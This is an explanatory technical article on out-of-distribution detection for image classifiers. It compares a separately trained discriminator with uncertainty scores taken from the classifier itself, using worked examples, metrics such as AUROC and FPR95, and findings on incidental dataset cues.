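# Detecting unfamiliar inputs: a separate out-of-distribution discriminator compared with one classifier's uncertainty

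## The two approaches and how they are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. Suppose a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is given a photograph of an aeroplane. The network computes one number for "cat" and one for "dog", and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The network has no output for "neither", so it classifies the aeroplane as a cat or a dog, and may give that label a probability close to one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same example and explain that the network learned features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane can happen to have some of those features even if it looks like neither animal.

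One approach is to train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. It is a binary classifier trained with cats and dogs as one class and a collection of other pictures as the other, and it outputs only the probability that a picture is familiar. The other approach uses the original classifier's uncertainty. If a picture of an aeroplane gets 55% "cat" and 45% "dog", the near-tie suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class (here 55%).

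A discriminator needs examples of OOD data, which someone has to choose. The basic uncertainty score needs only the classifier already in use, with no second network or OOD data. The same is true of scores that measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, though *Position* (2026) lists these separately from uncertainty methods.

A third option is to keep one classifier but train it on outliers as well. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trains the classifier to give every class equal probability when the input is an outlier, so a cat-or-dog classifier should give an aeroplane 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". Another way is to add a background class, an extra output for everything else. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, tries both methods and describes the extra class as demanding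 in practice because it assumes that the OOD data are known and labelled at training time.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution data come from the same probability distribution over inputs x and labels y as the classifier's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other. A shift has occurred when the distribution in use differs from the one in training. Researchers usually split this very broad definition in two.

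Semantic shift introduces a new class, like the aeroplane. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how the inputs look, so p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that most work on detection concerns semantic shift, because a good classifier should still recognise a cat photographed at night. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where one may want the system to decline any input that departs from its training data.

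OOD data can also be near or far. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near and a page of handwriting is far. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark, defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets as those that also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain similar photographs of other things. The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

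The rule gets harder to apply as the classifier gets broader. ImageNet has 1,000 varied categories, and the successor benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), acknowledges that labels no longer determine what is near to it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies define "near" and "far" quite differently, and that "near" typically just means difficult to detect. If so, the claim that near-OOD data are hard to detect is true by definition, and it helps to check which datasets a study calls "near".

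The last distinction, between training outliers and test outliers, concerns the discriminator most. Training outliers are the OOD examples used in training to stand in for whatever may turn up later. Test outliers are used to evaluate the detector. If both come from the same dataset, a good score shows only that the detector can tell two particular datasets apart. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, therefore proposed a test with three datasets: the familiar data, one set of outliers for training the detector, and another for testing it. They rotate the outlier sets through both roles and average the results, and they recommend sets with no labels in common. Avoiding shared labels is stricter than avoiding shared images, since two sets with no images in common could still both contain photographs of aeroplanes.

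### Kinds of uncertainty

A near-tie between "cat" and "dog" can have several causes. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate three.

Data uncertainty comes from the input itself, as when the animal is curled up with its face hidden and even a person couldn't say which it is. More training photographs would not help. Overlapping classes and wrong labels also cause data uncertainty. Model uncertainty is doubt about the network's parameters. If the training set held only twenty photographs, another twenty might have produced a rather different network. Unlike data uncertainty, this doubt shrinks as data accumulate. Distributional uncertainty arises because the input may not come from the training distribution at all, as with the aeroplane.

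Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty a "known-unknown", since a network can predict with high confidence that an input is ambiguous, and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". Much of the literature uses only two terms, aleatoric for data uncertainty and epistemic for model uncertainty, and Bayesian treatments count distributional uncertainty as epistemic. A flat softmax output is a poor signal for OOD detection because it looks the same whether the input is ambiguous, such as a hidden face, or unfamiliar, such as an aeroplane. Malinin and Gales designed the Dirichlet prior network, a classifier that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, to tell these cases apart.

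### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever the method, the detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. It passes inputs above the threshold to the classifier and flags those below it as unfamiliar. The following example uses ten photographs with invented scores. Each score is the maximum softmax probability, which cannot fall below 0.5 when there are two classes.

| Photograph | Source | Score |
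|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | In-distribution | 0.99 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.98 |
| Dog facing the camera | In-distribution | 0.97 |
| Dog from the side | In-distribution | 0.93 |
| Cat on a sofa | In-distribution | 0.88 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.71 |
| Wolf | OOD | 0.66 |
| Curled-up cat, face hidden | In-distribution | 0.62 |
| Truck | OOD | 0.58 |
| Page of handwriting | OOD | 0.54 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the detector rejects every OOD photograph except the aeroplane, but it also rejects two of the five cat and dog photographs. At 0.60, it accepts all five cats and dogs, but also the aeroplane, the fox and the wolf. A single error rate therefore depends as much on the threshold as on the detector.

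AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the need to choose a threshold. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposes AUROC as a standard measure for this task, gives a simpler interpretation. AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The first cat scores higher than all five OOD photographs, the next three animals score higher than four each, and the curled-up cat scores higher than two. The AUROC is therefore 19 out of 25, or 76%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

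FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only five cats and dogs, the threshold has to accept all of them, which lowers it to 0.62. Three of the five OOD photographs are then accepted, for an FPR95 of 60%. A few familiar but ambiguous inputs can raise FPR95 a lot. Without the curled-up cat, the threshold could stay at 0.88, only the aeroplane would be accepted, and FPR95 would be 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 76% to 85%.

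Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define FPR95 as above, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich define it as the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the ten photographs, their version gives 80%, because any threshold that flags the aeroplane also flags four of the five cats and dogs. AUROC is the same either way, but FPR95 figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

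Average precision is based on a ranking of the inputs from most to least suspicious. For each OOD input, we calculate the share of inputs ranked at or above it that are OOD, then average these shares, which gives about 82% here. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common OOD inputs are in the test.

### Why the choice matters for safety

Classifiers tend to fail without warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should pass difficult cases to a doctor. Engineers who have to show that a system is acceptably safe face the same problem, because their argument holds only for the conditions they designed for, which Hodge and colleagues call the operational design domain. A Chinese traffic sign is outside that domain for a self-driving car built for the European market, and once the car meets one, the guarantees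 no longer apply. The system therefore needs a way to detect such inputs. Anthony and colleagues report that US and EU regulatory guidance now also highlights the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

A discriminator has to learn from outliers that somebody thought of, but the inputs that most need catching are the ones nobody foresaw. If the engineers had foreseen the Chinese sign, they could have put it in the training data. Liang and colleagues objected early on that there can be infinitely many OOD examples, which they thought made training on them intractable. Shafaei and colleagues had a related worry about whether a "None" class should contain every possible array of pixels or only natural photographs. The older field of anomaly detection mostly avoided the question. According to *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), researchers classically trained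 anomaly detectors without any anomalies because it is so hard to build a dataset of everything that isn't normal.

Relying on the classifier's own uncertainty requires no list of outliers, which seems a strong advantage, but Li and colleagues' aeroplane example also counts against this approach. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane, and its uncertainty is about which of the two labels fits. The discriminator is at least trained to detect unfamiliar inputs, although from an incomplete set of examples. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the cues it learns from the chosen outliers carry over to others, which only experiments with separate test outliers can settle.

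### From 2016 to the current surveys

Statisticians were defining outliers by 1969, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), but work on OOD detection for deep networks is much more recent. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in October 2016. In 2017, Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the input to better separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. ODIN does not retrain the network, but it did make some use of outliers, because Liang and colleagues tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they tested.

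Classifiers trained on outliers arrived at about the same time. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains the network towards equal output probabilities on OOD samples. Since no collection could cover all such samples, it generates artificial ones close to the familiar data. Malinin and Gales's prior networks came in February 2018. That August, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) presented an early dedicated discriminator in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, a separate "OOD model" trained to tell road scenes from a general collection of more than a million photographs, which represented everything other than road scenes. In September, Shafaei and colleagues included an ordinary binary classifier among the methods in their three-dataset test. Outlier Exposure followed in December, using large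 and varied real datasets as the outliers.

Current surveys group these methods in overlapping but different ways. Yang and colleagues group them by type of computation (classification, density, distance or reconstruction) and place Outlier Exposure under classification. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) separates post-hoc methods, which read signals from a trained network, from training-based methods, which change how the network learns. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a similar distinction, but add a category for large pretrained models and divide the training-based methods by whether they use OOD data. Anthony and colleagues group methods by whether the detector is internal to the classifier or a separate model.

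The last two schemes are the useful ones for comparing a discriminator with a classifier's uncertainty, because the discriminator differs from a plain softmax score on both counts. It is a separate model, and it has trained on outliers. If the discriminator performs better, either difference could be the reason. A fairer test also trains a single classifier on the same outliers.

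## What a separate discriminator learns

A discriminator is an ordinary binary classifier. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output would match a short formula, which also explains most of the ways it can fail.

### Training

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained discriminators for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. They took outliers from OpenImages, a varied collection of almost nine million photographs, and shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. Each training step used 128 familiar images and 256 outliers. The loss averaged over each group separately before adding the two, so both sources carried equal weight even though OpenImages is about 180 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

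For each image x, the network outputs a number q(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is familiar. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log q(x) for a familiar image and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier. A familiar image that gets 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gets 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. The engineer then sets a threshold on q(x), as with any other detector.

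### The ideal output

Take one particular input x. Let p(x|in) and p(x|out) be its probability densities under the familiar data and the training outliers, and let p(in) and p(out) be the shares of the two sources in training. The expected loss at x is then

−p(x|in)p(in) log q − p(x|out)p(out) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best possible output:

p(in|x) = p(x|in)p(in) / [p(x|in)p(in) + p(x|out)p(out)].

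This is Bayes' rule for the probability that x came from the familiar data. Now write r(x) for the density ratio p(x|in)/p(x|out), and λ for p(out)/p(in), the number of outliers per familiar image. Dividing top and bottom by p(x|out)p(in) turns the formula into

p(in|x) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ).

A higher density ratio means a higher output, whatever λ is. Suppose an input is three times as likely among the familiar data as among the outliers. A discriminator trained on balanced data gives it a score of 0.75, and one trained with nine outliers per familiar image gives it 0.25. Both rank inputs in the same order, so the class balance doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on that order.

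The density ratio is also the best score for telling these two sources apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other score catches more outliers at the same false-alarm rate. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) stress that this optimum does not depend on the classifier's task. It would be the same if the classifier sorted its photographs by fur colour instead of species.

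All of this assumes a perfect estimate, but with finite data the class balance can matter. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments by Awaya and colleagues in which binary classifiers gave severely biased density ratios when the two samples differed in size or overlapped poorly. A biased ratio may still rank the inputs correctly, but this isn't guaranteed.

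### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number. The familiar data follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training outliers follow N(3,1), the same curve centred on 3, and the two have equal shares. The density ratio is exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x−3)²/2), which simplifies to exp(4.5 − 3x), so

p(in|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(3x − 4.5)).

The table gives this score at three points, next to the score from a second discriminator whose outliers are spread evenly between −10 and 10.

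| Input | Score, outliers from N(3,1) | Score, outliers uniform on [−10, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical familiar value) | 0.989 | 0.89 |
| 3 (typical training outlier in the first case) | 0.011 | 0.08 |
| −4 (unlike either source in the first case) | above 0.9999999 | 0.003 |

The first discriminator is as good as a detector can be on its own outliers. Its AUROC is 98%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar data also accepts about 9% of the outliers. But it scores −4 as more familiar than 0, the most typical familiar value, even though only about one familiar value in 16,000 lies at least as far from zero as −4. If the test outliers followed N(−4,1), the AUROC would be 0.2%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

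The discriminator is correct on the task it was trained for. A value of −4 is about 15 million times as likely under N(0,1) as under N(3,1), and the loss rewards only that comparison. The score therefore shows which of the two known sources fits the input better, though it is easy to misread as a measure of whether the input is familiar.

The second discriminator flags −4 because the outliers it was trained on include values on that side, but it is slightly worse at detecting values from N(3,1). When its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar data, it also accepts about 15% of values from N(3,1), compared with 9% for the specialised discriminator.

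The discriminator can also be unreliable on inputs that its training outliers don't cover. At x = 12, the uniform outliers have zero density and the bell curve has a tiny positive density, so the ideal output is exactly 1, which rates the input as certainly familiar. Where both densities are zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend training outliers whose distribution covers every possible input. No collection of photographs does that, and outside the collection the output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a discriminator trained in the ordinary way gave overconfident predictions on unseen data, particularly where training data were scarce.

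### Density estimation is discrimination against noise

A system can detect unfamiliar inputs without explicitly choosing outliers by using a generative model to estimate p(x|in), the density of the familiar data, and flagging any input to which the model assigns a low density. Ranking inputs by density alone is equivalent to training a discriminator against uniform noise, meaning pictures in which every pixel takes a random value. For such noise, p(x|out) is the same for every x, so the density ratio ranks inputs exactly as p(x|in) does. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the companion result that density is the optimal score if the OOD data are uniform.

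That is a bad assumption for images. Nearly every picture made of random pixels looks like television static, so a network can separate such pictures from photographs without learning anything about cats, dogs or aeroplanes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with two generative models (a PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder) and a discriminator trained against uniform noise. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the last column is the mean over the seven test sets other than uniform noise.

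| Detector | Uniform noise | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 | Mean without uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, PixelCNN++ | 100 | 7 | 89 | 53 | 57 |
| Density, variational autoencoder | 100 | 21 | 83 | 51 | 58 |
| Discriminator against noise | 100 | 71 | 35 | 47 | 46 |

All three distinguish photographs from noise perfectly but are nearly useless otherwise. The discriminator's loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data, leaving it little to learn from.

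In theory, ideal versions of these detectors would rank inputs identically, but the trained ones don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to chance, because random pixels almost never form a real picture and so neither kind of training controls how the detectors score other photographs. Chance can't fully explain the results on house numbers, where both density models score far below 50% because they consistently assign house numbers a higher density than the photographs they trained on. Järve and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same reversal, which they explain by density models giving more weight to an image's low-level statistics than to its content.

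Density also depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Stretching one part of the number line lowers the density of the data there, and Järve and colleagues show that a simple transformation of this kind can reverse which of two points has the higher density. The choice of coordinates can therefore change which points count as outliers. Stretching does not affect the density ratio, because it changes both densities by the same factor.

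Density models can work much better on other representations of an image than on its pixels. Järve and colleagues fitted a density model to the internal features of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 51% and 53% for the pixel models in the table. The models also differ in other ways, and the classifier used class labels to learn which features matter, so this method depends on labelled images.

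### The statistical framework

Training a classifier to distinguish normal data from artificial anomalies was a common heuristic before deep learning. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel gave it a theoretical basis in *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004) and developed that basis further in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005).

In this framework, normal data come from an unknown distribution Q. The user chooses a threshold ρ and a reference distribution µ that can be sampled. The density of Q relative to µ, written h(x), is again the density ratio, and an input counts as anomalous when h(x) is at most ρ. To find the anomalous region, the user labels samples from Q as positive and samples from µ as negative, and weights the two classes 1 to ρ. The ideal classifier then outputs h(x) / (h(x) + ρ), which is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ.

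In the one-dimensional example with uniform outliers, setting ρ to 1 makes everything beyond about ±2.04 anomalous, which flags 4% of the familiar data. Setting it to 0.1 moves the limits to about ±2.96 and flags 0.3%.

Steinwart and colleagues prove that the classification error approaches its minimum if and only if the region the classifier accepts approaches the true normal region. This was useful in practice because the true region is unknown, but classification error can be measured on fresh samples from Q and µ. They also show that the error of a suitably adapted support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, approaches the minimum as the number of samples grows, for any Q that has a density relative to µ.

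The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data and only for the chosen µ. Steinwart and colleagues state that µ and ρ are part of the definition of an anomaly, and they warn that artificial samples drawn in other ways may lead to poor results. If µ is N(3,1), then −4 is normal by definition, and the theorem guarantees that the classifier will learn to accept it.

One experiment tested the method on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, with each hour summarised by twelve features such as the number of sessions and the average bytes per session. With uniform noise as µ, the support vector machine did about as well as a mixture of bell curves, and both did better at most thresholds than a single bell curve or a support vector machine that used no reference samples. But the error was also measured relative to uniform noise, so the experiment compared how tightly each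 method enclosed normal traffic. It included no labelled intrusions.

### Advantages in principle

The discriminator's formula does not include the class label y, so the discriminator can train on any picture from the familiar source, labelled or not. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that neither Outlier Exposure nor a background class can directly use unlabelled pictures from that source.

For the same reason, ambiguous labels don't harm a discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same for all countries. An ideal classifier shown the common side gives every country the same probability, and Outlier Exposure with poker chips as the outliers trains it to do the same for a poker chip. A discriminator can tell the two apart, because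 both sides of a euro look unlike a poker chip. In the terms of the previous section, data uncertainty doesn't enter its score.

A separate discriminator also leaves the deployed classifier unchanged, so predictions on accepted inputs stay the same, and engineers can retrain the discriminator on new outliers without retesting the classifier. However, they must train and run a second network, and neither network benefits from the other's training. Bitterwolf and colleagues got better detection when they trained the two together.

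### Incidental cues

In the formula, x is the whole image, so any difference between the two sources affects the density ratio, even one unrelated to what the picture shows. If the familiar photographs were saved with one level of JPEG compression and the outliers with another, an ideal discriminator would make full use of that difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that such differences are easy to introduce by accident. If the two datasets are resized with different interpolation methods, the discriminator reaches 100% accuracy in training but is useless for detecting other outliers.

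Networks readily find such cues even when nobody has planted them. The best evidence comes from "Name That Dataset", a game Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011, in which a classifier has to identify which dataset a picture comes from. This is the discriminator's task with more sources. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three very large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the right source for 84.7% of held-out images, where guessing gives 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He split a single dataset at random into three as a control, accuracy on held-out images dropped to chance.

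Researchers disagree about what the networks detect. Liu and He degraded all the images with colour changes, noise, blur or lower resolution and retrained the networks. Accuracy mostly stayed between 75% and 81%, but fell to 68% when they reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the networks rely on more than low-level traces.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, kept one kind of information at a time. From a starting accuracy of 82.0%, they got the following:

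| What the network receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| A written caption, short or long | 63.8 to 66.1 |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5 |

Captions contain no pixels, so the collections must differ somewhat in what their pictures show. But average colour, which carries almost no information about content, still beats guessing by 15 points.

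Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the main cue is image size. The three collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing a picture to the network's standard 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces of its original size. To test this, they gave three trained networks computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures were made at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 out of 1,000 to DataComp. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 before enlarging it again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also trained networks on residual images, which show only the difference between a picture and a copy that has been shrunk and restored. Those networks reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. They also sorted the images into three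 groups by content, using features from a pretrained model called DINOv2 and no dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

The texture result is hard to explain without image size. The other results are less clear, because shrinking an image discards real detail along with the traces, and a residual image still contains the fine edges of whatever was in the picture. The grouping follows the largest differences between images, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets, and a simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features got 67%. Together with the caption results, these findings suggest that networks use both content and incidental cues, and that the incidental cues often account for much of their accuracy.

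Building the discriminator on top of a large pretrained model doesn't remove the problem. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 such models. A linear classifier could recover the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing from the features of models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, with more than 80% accuracy in the best cases. When Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each photograph to hide its content, they could still identify the camera's manufacturer from these models' features more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers.

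Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from sources they had seen but performed poorly on X-rays from new ones. The networks could pick up on differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. A discriminator is more exposed to this failure than these diagnostic classifiers because its two classes come from different sources by design.

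For the cat-and-dog system, such a discriminator might accept an aeroplane photographed with the same camera and software as the training pictures, and flag a cat photographed with a new phone. Testing on held-out images from the same two datasets would not reveal either mistake, because those images contain the same cues. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise making sure that no easily detected detail separates the training outliers from the familiar data. Using the same resizing method for both is a first step, but Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks could still distinguish identically resized collections because the original images had differed in size.

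## What one classifier's uncertainty measures

A classifier trained only on familiar pictures has no second source of data to compare them with, as a discriminator does, so any warning has to come from numbers the network already computes to choose a label. The network turns the pixels into a list of internal features, then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A score for how unfamiliar an input is can come from the features, the logits or the probabilities.

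### Four common scores

Write z_k for the logit of class k. The softmax probability of that class is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the p_k. Hendrycks and Gimpel found it misleading as a literal probability but useful for ranking inputs. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

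Entropy takes the probabilities of all the classes into account:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

The entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. With only two classes, such as cats and dogs, entropy ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. With three classes, the rankings can differ. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

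The energy score skips the softmax and uses the logits directly:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Lower energy means more familiar. The table compares the three scores on four invented pairs of logits.

| Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.04 | −5.01 |
| (10, 5) | 0.993 | 0.04 | −10.01 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.55 | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| (5.2, 5) | 0.55 | 0.69 | −5.80 |

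Adding 5 to both logits lowers the energy by 5 but doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor of exp(5) cancels in the softmax. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the energy score, gives a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

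The last row of the table could describe the picture of the curled-up cat with its face hidden. Both logits are high because the picture strongly resembles both animals, so the energy is low even though the label is uncertain. The softmax probability is the same as for (0.2, 0), where neither label has much support. Energy can therefore distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, at least when unfamiliar inputs produce low logits.

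Liu and colleagues found that switching from softmax to energy scores cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the datasets of textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training data, because training raises the logit of the correct class. But training also lowers the other logits, and the usual loss, −log p_y for the correct class y, depends only on the differences between logits. A cat image with logits (5, 0) has the same loss as one with logits (10, 5). The loss does not set the overall level of the logits, so if familiar inputs have lower energy, that is a by-product of how the network learned.

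Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their class averages. For an input with features h(x), the score is

M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

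The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, with each direction measured relative to its normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that differs from the average by 0.5 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 0.25, while one that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a squared distance of 25.

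Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data. This basic score had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. They also found that it worked better than ordinary distance, which ignores the spread. Li and colleagues found the opposite on the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance, the model fitted the familiar data worse but detected OOD images better.

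Ensembles train several networks separately, while Bayesian networks learn a distribution over one network's weights. Both need more computation because each input must pass through many networks or many sampled versions of one network. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, sampled 500 versions for their Bayesian scores. With 1,000 training digits, the average AUROC of entropy rose from 73% for an ordinary network to 92% for the Bayesian one, which also classified more accurately. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and pretrained weights, the gain was less than one percentage point.

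A larger training set reduces this advantage, because it shrinks model uncertainty but does not stop unfamiliar inputs from arriving. Li and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network.

### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity?

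Li and colleagues object that none of these scores measures what a detector needs, which is the probability that the input came from a different source. Softmax probability, entropy and energy measure how well the known labels fit, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. Li and colleagues doubt that a better formula can fix this, because the network may never have learned features that would reveal a different source, as their aeroplane example illustrates.

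Some of the evidence from Li and colleagues comes from familiar images with ambiguous labels. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from outside the classifier's 1,000 classes. Scores based on label uncertainty barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of about 60%. Ambiguous pixels in street images cause the same difficulty. The AUROC should be higher in ordinary use, because the ImageNet comparison leaves out the easy familiar images.

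The opposite error occurs when a network confidently labels an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy, entropy and the largest logit. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability's FPR95 ranged from 83% for ResNet-18, a small network, to 56% for the largest model, the vision transformer ViT-G/14. Every score did little better than chance on striped textures.

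These error rates depend heavily on the test images. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70% on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50 and the maximum softmax probability. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives 43% for the same architecture, score and dataset name. The two studies may have used different selections from iNaturalist, which is very large. Their figures for textures are much closer, at 66% and 61%.

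Detection based on a classifier's features can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on images of dogs. Separating cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. This is an extreme case, since a network trained on many classes has to learn more features, and Li and colleagues found that extensive pretraining generally improved detection.

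To estimate how well the features could support detection, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from real OOD images using those features. They tested it on held-out images from the same two datasets and treated its performance as an upper bound for any score based on the same features. Across 12 models, the linear classifier beat the best of six scores that used no OOD examples. This held even for ViT-G/14, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, although the linear classifier still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

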